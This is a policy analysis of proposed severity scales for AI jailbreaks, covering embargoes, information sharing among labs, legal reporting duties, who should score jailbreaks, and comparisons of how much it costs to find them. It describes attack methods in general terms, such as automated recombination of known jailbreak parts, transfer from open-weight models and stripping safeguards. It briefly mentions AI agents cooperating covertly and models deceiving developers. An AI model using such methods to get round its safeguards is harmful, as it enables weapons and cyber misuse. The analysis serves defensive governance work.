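In software, a single deadline sets both when the company should have a fix ready and when the researcher can publish the details. For jailbreaks, greater severity is a reason to shorten that deadline, because the lab should fix the problem sooner, but also a reason to lengthen it, because the details are more dangerous to publish.

Labs could handle this by shortening the embargo as severity rises, while also reducing what the researcher can publish when it ends. The table shows one way to do this with the July draft's levels. The embargo periods are invented, and are longer than the invented repair deadlines given earlier.

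| Level | Embargo | What the researcher can publish afterwards, even without a fix |
|---|---|---|
| CJS-0, informational | None | Everything |
| CJS-1, low | 90 days | The full technique |
| CJS-2, medium | 60 days | The full technique, without the model's dangerous answers |
| CJS-3, high | 30 days | A general description, without working prompts |
| CJS-4, critical | 14 days | A notice that names the lab, the model and the level |

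A lab that underrated a jailbreak would get more time to fix it, but the researcher who reported it could also publish more. If the lab rated a technique CJS-0, it would be claiming that the technique gave attackers nothing new, so it could hardly object when the researcher published it. That would give labs a reason not to underrate jailbreaks. If a rating was too low, though, publication would harm the public, so someone outside the lab should check low ratings before anyone publishes.

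The table gives researchers less power over the worst jailbreaks. A software company knows that Project Zero will publish if the company misses the deadline. An AI lab knows that no responsible researcher would publish a way to get help with chemical weapons, so pressure would have to come from the notice, from governments that had the full details, or from published figures on how long each lab takes.

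Even a bare notice carries some risk, because attackers learn from it that a model has a weakness worth looking for. They would learn much more from news of a universal jailbreak in a model that had resisted thousands of hours of testing than from news of one more in a model where researchers had already found dozens.

Labs already publish some bad news about their models. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, released in September 2026 with six reports, describes how the company will investigate and disclose unintended behavior by its models. It doesn't cover jailbreaks that outsiders report, but OpenAI could publish short notices about those in much the same way.

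A rating could also help decide which other developers to warn before publication if it counted the vendors a technique affects, as 0DIN's score does. The July draft doesn't count them, so a lab that has nearly fixed a jailbreak might rate it low while it still works perfectly on a rival's model. The simplest rule would be to warn every affected developer of anything above CJS-0 and end the embargo only after all of them have had the same time to respond. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* gives jailbreaks as an example of what its members may share, but a researcher outside those firms is not party to that agreement.

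Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can't fix every copy, because people can keep running the old version on their own computers, however long the embargo lasts. When a technique works on such a model, the researcher may have to withhold the prompts permanently.

### When publishing raises the score

An embargo table would be hard to use under the July draft, because publishing a secret jailbreak raises its discoverability score to the maximum and can change its severity level.

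The printer jailbreak's original total was 5, which is medium under the invented limits used earlier. According to the table above, the researcher could publish the full technique after 60 days. But if it still worked then, publishing it would immediately add 4 points and raise the rating to high, which would allow her to publish only a general description.

The higher score makes sense for triage, since a lab has to hurry once criminals can look the technique up. It works badly as a guide to whether someone should publish, or as a record of how strong a lab's safeguards are. Suppose researchers find ten equally serious jailbreaks at each of two labs. One lab makes the researchers sign NDAs, and the other lets them publish. The first lab could report ten medium jailbreaks and the second ten high ones, even though their safeguards were equally weak. If the clearinghouse published figures based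 on these levels, it would reward the lab that kept researchers quiet.

Researchers would have a bad incentive too, because someone tired of waiting could post the technique to make the lab treat it as more urgent. Anthropic also doesn't define a trusted reporter, so a lab might give a score of 0 to a tester it employs and a higher score to a stranger who has kept the same secret just as carefully.

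The first version may have removed the problem, since discoverability isn't among the criteria Ferreira lists. But if ease of deployment covers how easily an attacker can find the technique, that criterion has the same problem.

A lab using the July draft could score each jailbreak as it stands and also calculate what the score would be if the technique were public. The table gives both scores for the printer jailbreak, along with the score after a complete fix.

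| | Secret, still works | Public, still works | Public, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Breadth | 1 | 1 | not scored |
| Ease of weaponization | 1 | 1 | not scored |
| Discoverability | 0 | 4 | not scored |
| Total | 5 | 9 | none |
| Level | CJS-2, medium | CJS-3, high | CJS-0, informational |

The lab would use the secret score to decide how soon to fix the jailbreak, and the public score to decide how much the researcher could reveal before a fix. Here she could publish a general description after 30 days. Once the fix was complete, she could publish the rest, provided the technique didn't work on anyone else's model. If the fix was only partial, the lab would have to score what remained. Even Anthropic's new classifier doesn't stop Amazon's technique every time, and someone with many accounts and a lot of patience might still get through.

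Scoring twice stops publication from upsetting the rule, but it creates a smaller problem. If every jailbreak gets 4 points for being public, even one that scores 1 for capability gain and 0 for everything else totals 5, which is medium, so no jailbreak can be rated low. The lab would have to change the score limits between levels, or leave discoverability out of the sum and record whether the technique was secret or public.

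Published figures on each lab's safeguards should also leave it out, so that a lab couldn't improve its record with an NDA. The lab would still need to estimate how long the secret would last. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the universal jailbreaks in Gleave's research came from combining simple techniques that were already public. Someone else could find such a combination during the embargo, even if the researcher kept her promise.

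## Could ratings help labs warn one another and inform governments?

A jailbreak reported to one lab may also work on other developers' models, and governments may want to know about it if it is dangerous enough. The large developers can already warn one another privately under an information-sharing agreement that the Forum's members signed in March 2025. A rating could help a lab decide which jailbreaks to share and help the other labs decide how quickly to read the reports, but none of the four labs appears to have said it will attach the Forum's ratings to what it shares. Using the same rating with governments is harder, because a high rating might lead to legal duties or an order to withdraw a model.

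### What the labs can share now

The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, including jailbreaks. Threats are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, so a lab could pass on details of a group it had caught trying to do this. Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum kept the list short so that the teams who build defences get information they can act on.

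A lab that receives information may use it only for nine purposes, all related to safety and security:

- detecting threats
- developing models safely
- planning for incidents
- evaluating models
- improving safeguards
- safety research
- writing internal safety policies
- monitoring for misuse
- finding and fixing weaknesses in its own systems

A lab could therefore use another lab's jailbreak to train its own model to refuse, but not to advertise its rival's poor safeguards. The list of permitted uses also doesn't include passing the information to a government, and the Forum says it is still exploring sharing with governments.

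Competitors take legal risks when they exchange information. A detailed jailbreak report can reveal how a lab's classifiers work, which the lab may regard as a trade secret. Competition authorities may also object if rivals use a safety meeting to coordinate product launches. The Forum says its legal and technical systems keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

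The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, repositories of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum has also used the information-sharing agreement to develop guidance on how models should answer dual-use questions about biology and cybersecurity, and datasets for testing them. In May, the Forum said the sharing had led to concrete safety improvements at member firms.

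Outsiders can't check any of this, because neither document gives the number of jailbreaks shared, which firms shared them, how long they took to do so, or an example of a safeguard that improved as a result. The repositories could hold thousands of serious jailbreaks or a few dozen old prompts that no longer work. The prompts have to stay secret, but totals would be of little use to attackers. If members rated what they shared, the Forum could publish how many jailbreaks they had exchanged at each severity level and how many days they usually took to warn one another.

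### What a rating could add

The Frontier Model Forum warns that members may share so much low-value information, without context or priorities, that nobody can find what matters. It also warns that they may share too little because nobody has decided who needs to know what.

An agreed threshold could help with both problems. Members might promise to share any jailbreak rated medium or above within a day, and to send those rated low in a monthly batch. A lab that found a serious jailbreak would then have less discretion over whether to tell its competitors. The agreement is voluntary, though, so the other members could do little if a lab kept quiet.

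A standard severity level would also help the lab that receives a warning. An engineer who gets a warning late on a Friday could use the level to help decide whether to call colleagues in or wait until Monday, especially if the sender included the four scores, the date and the tools it used for comparison. The sender could give every member the level and a general description, and share the working prompts only with the teams that will test them.

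Suppose a repository holds 2,000 jailbreaks, and a lab about to release a new model has time to test 200. The lab might do better to start with techniques that worked on many tasks and took little effort than with those at the highest severity levels, because capability gain depends heavily on the model. A technique that produced nothing useful from a weak model two years ago might produce something dangerous from a strong one now.

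Under the July draft, scoring stops when a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, so a repository's records of jailbreaks rated CJS-0 would have no scores for breadth or ease. Labs that want a useful repository should fill in all four scores even when the level is already settled.

### One finding at four labs

Suppose a trusted tester tells Lab A about a jailbreak that gets its model to find unknown flaws in hospital software. Lab A rates the jailbreak medium and warns Labs B, C and D the same afternoon. Each asks for the prompts and tries them on its own model. The levels in this table use the invented limits from earlier sections.

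| Lab | Result of the test | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Finds several new flaws after some retries | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | CJS-2, medium |
| B | Refuses every time | not scored | not scored | not scored | not scored | No jailbreak |
| C | Finds more flaws and writes working attacks on the first try | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 | CJS-3, high |
| D | Finds only flaws that free scanners also find | 0 | not scored | not scored | not scored | CJS-0, informational |

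Lab C has the most urgent work to do, even though the warning it received was rated only medium. Lab A's rating was right for its own model. Lab C could use that rating to decide how soon to run the test, but it needed its own rating to decide how soon to fix the problem.

If the tester had gone to Lab D first, Lab D would have rated the jailbreak CJS-0, which is below the threshold for a warning. Lab C would have heard nothing, and its model would have kept writing attacks on hospital software for anyone who found the technique.

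A threshold based on the sender's own rating therefore fails when the sender has the weaker model. Members could avoid this by sharing every technique that gets past a safeguard and using the rating only to decide how fast to send it, but that would bring back some of the noise the Forum worries about. Alternatively, Lab D could try the technique on the other labs' public models before closing the report. Those labs' usage policies forbid jailbreaking, so the members would first have to give one another permission.

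### Which models does it work on?

The July draft has no place to record what Labs B, C and D found. Anthropic's proposed breadth axis doesn't count how many developers' models a technique affects. A technique that does one thing on every developer's model would get a lower breadth score than one that does ten things on a single model. Other labs would probably rather hear about the first technique.

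0DIN's score does count them, and the Forum's first version might too, depending on what "scope" means in the criteria that Ferreira lists.

If the severity score included the number of affected developers, Lab A's rating might fall when Lab C fixed its model, even though Lab A's model would be just as easy to misuse as before. A list of affected models next to the severity level would be more useful. It would show whom to warn, and members could update it without changing anyone's rating.

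How much this matters depends on how often jailbreaks transfer, meaning that they work on models other than the one they were found on. There seems to be no published transfer rate for the four labs' current models, but several findings show that transfer happens. In September 2026, a guest on the CyberScoop podcast episode *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* described jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that also worked on frontier systems. That is worrying because anyone can download an open-weight model and practise on it where the labs can't monitor them.

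A jailbreak can also keep working on the next version of a model. FAR.AI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro for *Security Stress Test* (2026) and found that a public jailbreak for its predecessor worked without changes. Low-skill attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time in every area tested. DeepSeek is not a member of the Forum, and the model's safeguards were unusually weak, so the result is weak evidence about whether jailbreaks transfer between the four labs. But it suggests that a lab should keep old jailbreaks and try them on each new model.

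Other tests show large differences between models. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. FAR.AI found an even wider gap in the tests for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, where two models resisted jailbreaking and two did not. Neither set of results gives a transfer rate, which is how often the techniques that beat one model also beat another.

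Low success rates also make it hard for a lab to establish that a jailbreak doesn't work on its own model. If attempts were independent, 50 tries would produce at least one success about half the time at a success rate of 1.4%, and about 95% of the time at 5.7%. Lab B should therefore report how many times it tried the jailbreak before concluding that its model was safe.

Even if the exact prompts fail on another lab's model, the method that produced them may still work. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes an automated attack method that the UK's AI Security Institute developed in February 2026. In April the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. According to Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, the institute also found a jailbreak for single exchanges with that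 model within hours, and extended it to longer tasks by AI agents within days. The same testers got past two labs' safeguards quickly, though the prompts that worked on one lab's model might not have worked on the other's. A lab that receives a warning should therefore test variations on the technique as well as the prompts it was sent.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

Governments are involved in more than one way. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief distinguishes information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, which people often treat as the same thing. The last row of the table adds how a rating might be used in each.

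| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happens | All the time | After an event that meets set criteria | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Who takes part | Labs, researchers, governments and civil society | A lab notifies an authority | Mainly the lab's own teams, with outside help if needed |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Government oversight | Containing the damage and recovering |
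| Usual basis | Voluntary | Required by law or an agreement | The lab's own plans |
| Possible use of a rating | Deciding what to share first | Helping to define what a lab must report | Deciding how many people to call in |

The Forum warns against requiring labs to file a report with a regulator whenever they share a finding with other labs, because this would give them a good reason to share less. It thinks voluntary channels are usually better for near misses and early warning signs. It also wants reporting deadlines that leave time for proper analysis, because a lab that has to explain an incident before understanding it will probably get something wrong.

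The Forum's members would be among the companies that had to report, so they have an interest in keeping reporting duties narrow, but their argument is still plausible. If a law required labs to report every jailbreak rated high or above, a lab that wasn't sure whether a jailbreak was medium or high would have another reason to choose medium. It might also put off rating the jailbreak, which would leave other labs without a warning.

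But the Forum also wants reporting rules to use definitions that every company can apply consistently, tied to concrete thresholds or types of harm. A common severity scale seems well suited to that. However, the more a high rating requires a lab to do, the less willing the lab may be to give one.

A government could reduce the problem by requiring labs to report jailbreaks whether or not they warn one another. For example, a lab might have to report any critical jailbreak in its own model within a few days of confirming it. Sharing a warning would then create no extra paperwork for the lab. A lab could still underrate the jailbreak, so the government would need some way to check the rating.

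### Would a high rating create a legal duty?

Under current rules, a high rating alone probably wouldn't require a lab to report a jailbreak. The main reporting duties in the European Union and California depend mostly on harm that has already happened, while a rating describes harm that a jailbreak could make possible.

All four labs have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can meet their obligations under the AI Act. The code gives a developer two days to make a first report if its model is involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days for a death. A sample safety framework for developers from METR (2025) also sets reporting deadlines "based on incident severity".

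Severity there means how bad the incident was. If a tester privately reports a CJS-4 jailbreak and the lab fixes it before anyone misuses it, there is no serious incident to report. But if criminals use a CJS-1 jailbreak in an attack that shuts down a hospital and a patient dies, the lab may have to report the incident within days, even if the jailbreak seemed to add little when the lab scored it.

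Developers who sign the code also commit to updating a model's safety report if they have reasonable grounds to think their case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. A jailbreak rated critical with no fix in sight could well give them such grounds, but one rated low almost certainly wouldn't.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes, and deaths or injuries caused by stolen model weights or by loss of control of a model. They also include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, even if no one is injured. A jailbreak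 that a researcher finds and reports doesn't normally fit any of these categories.

Neither set of rules mentions the Forum's ratings, because the ratings are newer than both. A later version of METR's sample framework, METR (2025), draws on SB 53 as well as the EU code, but METR cautions that even this version may not fully comply with them. A lab would be unwise to treat a CJS level as legal advice. It could still keep the rating and the supporting evidence to show officials what the lab knew, and when, if someone later used the jailbreak to cause harm.

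### What a rating could have changed in June 2026

A rating would have been most useful in June, when the Fable 5 dispute began. According to CNAS, Anthropic described Amazon's finding as a potential narrow jailbreak supported only by "verbal evidence", while the administration emphasized its source, which it called a "highly credible trusted partner". Scoring the jailbreak would have required the prompts, the outputs and a list of tools for comparison, all of which Amazon could have sent to Anthropic and the government together. Amazon and Anthropic had both signed the Forum's agreement by then, but it is unclear whether Amazon used it.

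Scores might also have shown early that the two sides differed mainly on capability gain. The government's specialists could then have focused on checking Anthropic's comparison with weaker models.

Ratings could also have helped officials compare Amazon's jailbreak with the UK institute's, which was already in Anthropic's documentation when Fable 5 came out. If Amazon's was no worse, officials would have had to explain why they saw the model as a national security threat on Friday when it had been acceptable on Tuesday.

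CNAS wants the US government to have a permanent process for such cases, run by CAISI and the NSA. They would collect reports, reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, test it on models from across the industry and judge its severity. That would also produce the list of affected developers that the July draft lacks. CNAS proposes four axes:

- **Universality:** whether the jailbreak works on one prompt, many prompts in one field, or several fields.
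- **Depth:** whether it works for a single answer, a longer conversation, or a long task that an agent carries out by itself.
- **Unlocks:** how dangerous the resulting help is, including whether attackers could already get it elsewhere.
- **Diffusion:** how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique.

Three of these overlap with the July draft, but the draft has no direct counterpart to depth. Depth matters to a government because a jailbreak that lasts through a long task might let an agent carry out most of an attack, while one that fails after a single answer leaves the attacker to do the rest.

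Under the CNAS proposal, higher risk would lead to a stronger and faster response. The government's options would range from having the lab patch the jailbreak to cutting off public access, with wider safeguard changes and identity checks for users in between. The government could also help protect likely targets. If a jailbreak made attacks on water companies easier, for example, officials could warn those companies while the lab worked on a fix.

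A rating could not have settled everything in June. The government may have been worried about what Fable 5's underlying model could do if someone found a better jailbreak, and a narrow jailbreak can be a sign that a broader one is possible. The July draft scores the jailbreak that someone has found but not the chance that the next one will be worse, which a government responsible for national security could reasonably care about more.

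A rating also would not have shown officials how long to wait for a fix, or stopped them from using export controls. If the order was partly a response to suspicion that a group linked to China had access to Mythos 5, as the Washington Examiner reported, a low score for Amazon's jailbreak might have made little difference.

Since then, Anthropic has promised some government partners more early access to models that materially advance capabilities, according to Quartz (2026). Officials who have tested a model before its release will be able to compare a later jailbreak with their earlier results. The White House has also announced a framework for evaluating frontier models, but it is not releasing the framework publicly, Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*. So outside researchers can't tell whether the framework covers jailbreak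 severity, or what level of severity would lead the government to act.

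## What have researchers and others said, and who should do the scoring?

The first version had drawn very little public comment by early December 2026, less than a month after its release. Ferreira's article in Tom's Hardware on 10 November is the only known press report about it. It ran under the line "One ounce of prevention is worth a pound of cure", which sounds approving but isn't an assessment. None of the four labs is known to have commented separately, and no comment is known from any named safety researcher, security practitioner, jailbreak finder or government official. Some may have commented in places hard to search, such as closed chat groups.

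This silence doesn't imply agreement. The companies behind all four labs have seats on the Forum's board, so they presumably accepted the release, but that doesn't commit them to using the ratings. Outside researchers may not have heard of the scheme, or may be waiting to see whether any lab adopts it.

### Reactions to Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic's own proposal drew a little more comment in the summer. Mitchell covered the July draft as news on 3 July. The most detailed known response is from a commentator at Resilient Cyber, who was replying to the June announcement, not the detailed scoring rules. The commentator called the four criteria "a solid foundation" but worried about who would own them. If AI developers maintain the scale that rates their own models, they will face the same doubts as software companies that maintain their own scoring systems.

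Resilient Cyber would prefer an existing security organisation to take over the work, and suggests OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance or the Coalition for Secure AI. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, has called for a vendor-neutral standard. Resilient Cyber's first choice is OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), though Resilient Cyber's commentator helped found AIVSS and admits to being biased about it. AIVSS was still at version 0.8 that summer. It covers many problems besides jailbreaks, including data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from.

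Moving the scale to OWASP wouldn't remove the labs' influence, because the founding members of AIVSS include representatives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. But the members also include people from the NSA, CISA, MIT and JP Morgan, so the labs would find it harder to change the rules in their favour.

Resilient Cyber most fears that every lab and every regulator will have its own scale. That has partly happened. By November 2026 there were at least five schemes for rating jailbreaks or AI flaws: 0DIN's, AIVSS, the July draft, the CNAS proposal and the Forum's first version. The Forum's release could reduce the number if its members drop their own scales, but nobody outside the industry has to do the same.

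FIRST maintains CVSS, but software companies, government databases and security firms do most of the scoring. Similarly, even if OWASP owned the jailbreak scale, a lab could still score a jailbreak in its own model and underrate it.

### Why a lab might score its own jailbreaks

The best argument for letting the affected lab do the scoring is that it has the most information. It can run the model with the classifiers switched off, search its logs for the technique, and ask the people who built the safeguards why the safeguards failed. It also needs a rating within hours, to decide whether to call in engineers at the weekend. Sending every report to outsiders would take longer, even though most reports will probably be minor, and each extra person who saw the prompts could leak them.

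Labs that score their own jailbreaks have a reason to rate them low, because a high rating means more work and worse publicity. Gleave has found that labs contest the severity of outside findings. Brundage (2026), writing with co-authors from more than 20 institutions, warns that outsiders have no reliable way to judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate.

The July draft's floor is a partial answer, since a rater can raise the provisional level but can't lower it. But the lab also chooses the scores that produce that level. Suppose a fair rater would give a jailbreak 3 for capability gain, 2 for breadth, 3 for ease of weaponization and 1 for discoverability, for a total of 9, which is high under the invented limits used earlier. The lab scores capability gain as 2, because it compares the jailbroken model with a rival model that it has given a lot of help,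 and breadth as 1, because it tries the technique on only a few tasks. The total is now 7, or medium. The lab can't lower the rating any further, but the jailbreak should have been rated high.

The floor also doesn't require a lab to raise a level. If a jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in banking software, the rater may raise the level, but a lab that wants a low rating can leave it unchanged.

The rule is more useful inside a lab. Suppose an engineer rates a jailbreak high, and an executive worried about a product launch wants it rated medium. The executive has to argue that one of the four scores is wrong, rather than just overrule the engineer. If the lab records the change, an auditor can later ask what justified it.

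Letting an outside body choose the inputs would be a stronger protection. That body could keep the list of tools for measuring capability gain, set the tasks for measuring breadth, and fix the number of attempts. The lab would still run the tests, so it could act quickly.

Outsiders could then rescore a random sample of the lab's reports. They would have to allow for honest disagreement, which is common with CVSS. Suppose they rescore 30 reports and choose a different level for eight. That alone wouldn't suggest bias, but bias would be much more likely if the lab's level was the lower one in all eight cases. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, the chance of this would be 1 in 256. The lab might just have a stricter idea of what counts as severe, but it would have to explain why.

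### What other labs could add

A panel of labs would have powerful models of its own, which most outside experts lack. These would help it judge capability gain, which depends partly on what other models can do. If Anthropic says its rivals' models can find the same flaws, OpenAI and Google can test their own. A low rating from competitors would also be more convincing than one from the affected lab, because competitors might benefit from a high one.

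They might benefit too much, though, because a critical rating could lead a government to take a rival's best model offline, as happened to Fable 5. Panel members might also go easy on one another, since each would expect its own jailbreaks to be judged later. Those incentives wouldn't reliably cancel out. Amazon's incentives were also mixed in June, when it reported the jailbreak while investing in Anthropic and selling access to Anthropic's models.

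The Forum would be the natural host for a panel, but its members may first have to change their information-sharing agreement. The agreement permits nine uses of shared information, and judging whether a competitor has rated its own jailbreak correctly isn't clearly one of them.

### Who would pay an independent scorer?

An independent body would have no model of its own to protect. It could also compare every lab's jailbreaks with the same list of tools, so that two labs couldn't get different ratings just by choosing different comparisons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have proposed a clearinghouse that would work this way.

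A bill in the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would create organisations that might be able to score jailbreaks. According to a July summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), the government would license independent verification organisations, and every very large frontier developer would have to retain one to continually assess whether its risk monitoring and mitigations kept catastrophic risk acceptably low. The summary doesn't mention jailbreak ratings, but a verifier could hardly judge a lab's mitigations without looking at how people had got past them.

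The difficulty is that the verifier would be assessing its own customer. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the mortgage investments they were selling, and many investments with top ratings later collapsed. A government licence would help, because a verifier that was too lenient could lose it, but only if someone in government noticed the leniency.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) proposed a slower route in an August blueprint. Government examiners would do the checking at first. Accredited private verifiers would help only once the market for them was strong and could resist control by the companies they check. That would avoid relying too early on a few small firms with a few very large customers.

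Another problem is that few organisations have the expertise to test a frontier model's safeguards well, and some that do, including FAR.AI, already work with the labs. These ties don't make their findings wrong, but an independent scorer would need to disclose them and keep people with a stake in a lab from working on that lab's ratings.

### What government could do that others can't

A government can force a lab to hand over evidence and punish it for lying. It may also have secret intelligence about what criminals and foreign states are trying to do, which would help it judge how much a jailbreak adds to their abilities.

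FAR.AI, Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other groups asked for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits in a letter to Senate leaders that ARI (2026) published in September. They argued that "tech companies cannot be allowed to set their own rules" for the safety of their products. The letter is about AI safety law in general and doesn't respond to the July draft, but these groups are unlikely to trust jailbreak ratings written by companies.

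*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) is the most detailed proposal for a government scale. It names no author, so readers can't tell whose interests it reflects. Under the plan, the US standards institute NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly set hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards required at each. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

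The scheme draws on the Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's biosafety levels for laboratories. A laboratory that handles a more dangerous germ needs stronger containment, whether or not anything has ever leaked. Similarly, a hazard level would describe what a model could do and how well its developer must protect it, whereas a jailbreak rating describes how badly one protection has failed.

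The two could work together. No jailbreak can unlock an ability that the model doesn't have, so officials who had tested a model without its safeguards would know the worst that a jailbreak could do. They could then question a lab that gave a low severity rating to a broad jailbreak of a very dangerous model. The November plan would also place federal examiners inside the leading developers, with full access to their models and facilities. These examiners could check a disputed rating the same day. Companies that knowingly concealed serious risks or misrepresented their systems' safety could face civil liability and penalties, but the plan discusses these under AI for high-risk military and intelligence work, so it isn't clear whether they would apply to an ordinary chatbot.

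Government scoring has its own conflicts of interest and other problems. Officials may overrate a jailbreak because they would get more blame for failing to stop an attack than for taking a model offline unnecessarily. The NSA also uses software flaws for spying, so it may not be neutral about a model that finds them. And because labs sell their models around the world, a lab could face three official ratings for the same jailbreak if the US, UK and EU each scored it differently.

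A sensible arrangement might be for the lab to give the first rating, since it has to act on it, and for an independent body to confirm or change that rating within a few days. Government specialists could focus on the high and critical ratings, along with any zero rating that the person who reported the jailbreak disputes. The lab would still handle most reports, but hiding a serious one would be risky.

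### How far safeguards differ

A comparison that FAR.AI published on 29 July 2026 is the best evidence that outsiders can learn something the labs haven't told them. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, labs had usually compared a model's safeguards only with those of their own previous model. That can show improvement, but not whether a competitor's safeguards are much better.

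FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into basic parts and built software that recombined the parts automatically. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models under the same conditions, asking for help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber attacks. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one of these areas. It then estimated how much an attacker using the same software would have to spend to find one.

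| Model | Developer | In the Forum? | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | xAI, now SpaceXAI | No | $58 for one that worked in every area, or $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Yes | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Yes | None found, probably over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Yes | None found, probably over $14,000 |

The gap between Grok 4.5 and the two strongest models is more than 240-fold. FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weaker models, some of them built from parts that anyone could find online in about 15 minutes. FAR.AI assumed an attacker who makes little effort, but a skilled one could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some models.

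The prices apply only to FAR.AI's own software and a chosen set of attacks, some of which it deliberately held back, so a different method might break the stronger models for less. They measure the cost of finding a jailbreak, not its sale price, and they don't measure how much the answers would help someone who already had other tools. But FAR.AI ran the same attacks on every model, so a difference this large is unlikely to be an accident.

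The results also show that a rating for a single jailbreak can leave out how many others the model has. Fixing one universal jailbreak, even one rated critical, barely slows an attacker down if the model has hundreds, but it could matter a great deal if the model has very few. Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a minimum standard that lists attacks any frontier model should withstand, using defences that some developers already run. Governments could require it when they buy AI systems. For a lab like Google, meeting such a standard would probably do more good than carefully ranking hundreds of jailbreaks.

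Later tests cover newer models but measure different things. In Gray Swan's biological test, which compares 54 models, 6.2% of single attempts succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. That rate is slightly higher than in the chemical test, where Gemini did worse than GPT-6.2 Astra. These results are consistent with Google's weaker result in July, but they can't show whether its safeguards have improved since then.

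On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines four public tests with a new test of whether refusals hold up against common jailbreak techniques. It also measures whether models answer harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would be impossible to jailbreak but useless.

### Developers outside the Forum

Someone who can't get help from one model will probably try another, so the capable model with the weakest safeguards matters most. The Forum can do little about models from companies that haven't joined, such as SpaceXAI and DeepSeek. It also requires new members to have a track record on safety, so the developers with the weakest safeguards may be the least likely to get in. Gemini 3.1 Pro's result shows that membership doesn't guarantee strong safeguards either.

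A developer doesn't have to join the Forum to use its ratings, and outsiders could rate a jailbreak in SpaceXAI's model without the company's permission. Security researchers already do this with CVSS when a software company won't score its own flaws. Outsiders would have less evidence than SpaceXAI because they couldn't search its logs or switch off its safeguards. But they could measure how many tasks the jailbreak worked on and how many attempts it took, and a published rating might embarrass the company into replying.

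Open-weight models are a harder case. Anyone who downloads one can run it without the developer's classifiers and train it further until it stops refusing, which makes a jailbreak unnecessary. Several Forum members, including Meta, Google and OpenAI, have released such models.

The July draft gives odd results for open-weight models. Suppose a developer is about to release one that is much better at hacking than any existing tool. Removing its safeguards would unlock every kind of attack the model can help with, and someone would soon post an unprotected version that anyone could use. If a rater treated this as a jailbreak, it would score 4 for breadth, 4 for ease, 4 for discoverability and 3 for capability gain, for a total of 15, or critical. A week after the release, the unprotected version is already widely available, so removing the safeguards again adds nothing. The capability gain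 is then zero and the rating is CJS-0, even though the danger remains and the developer can no longer fix it.

The release also affects how other labs' jailbreaks should be rated. Attackers can keep an open-weight model forever, so raters should compare jailbreaks with what that model can do without safeguards. If it is as good at hacking as a lab's protected model, jailbreaking the protected model adds little to what attackers can already do. Raters could reasonably leave a rival's jailbroken model out of the comparison if the rival can still repair it.

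For open-weight models, a severity judgment is therefore most useful if it is made before release and covers the whole model with its safeguards removed. The hazard levels in *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* fit that task better than a jailbreak rating. But if a high level required safeguards that users couldn't remove, developers might be unable to release the most capable models as open weights. American agencies would also have no direct control over a developer in another country, and people could still download its model.
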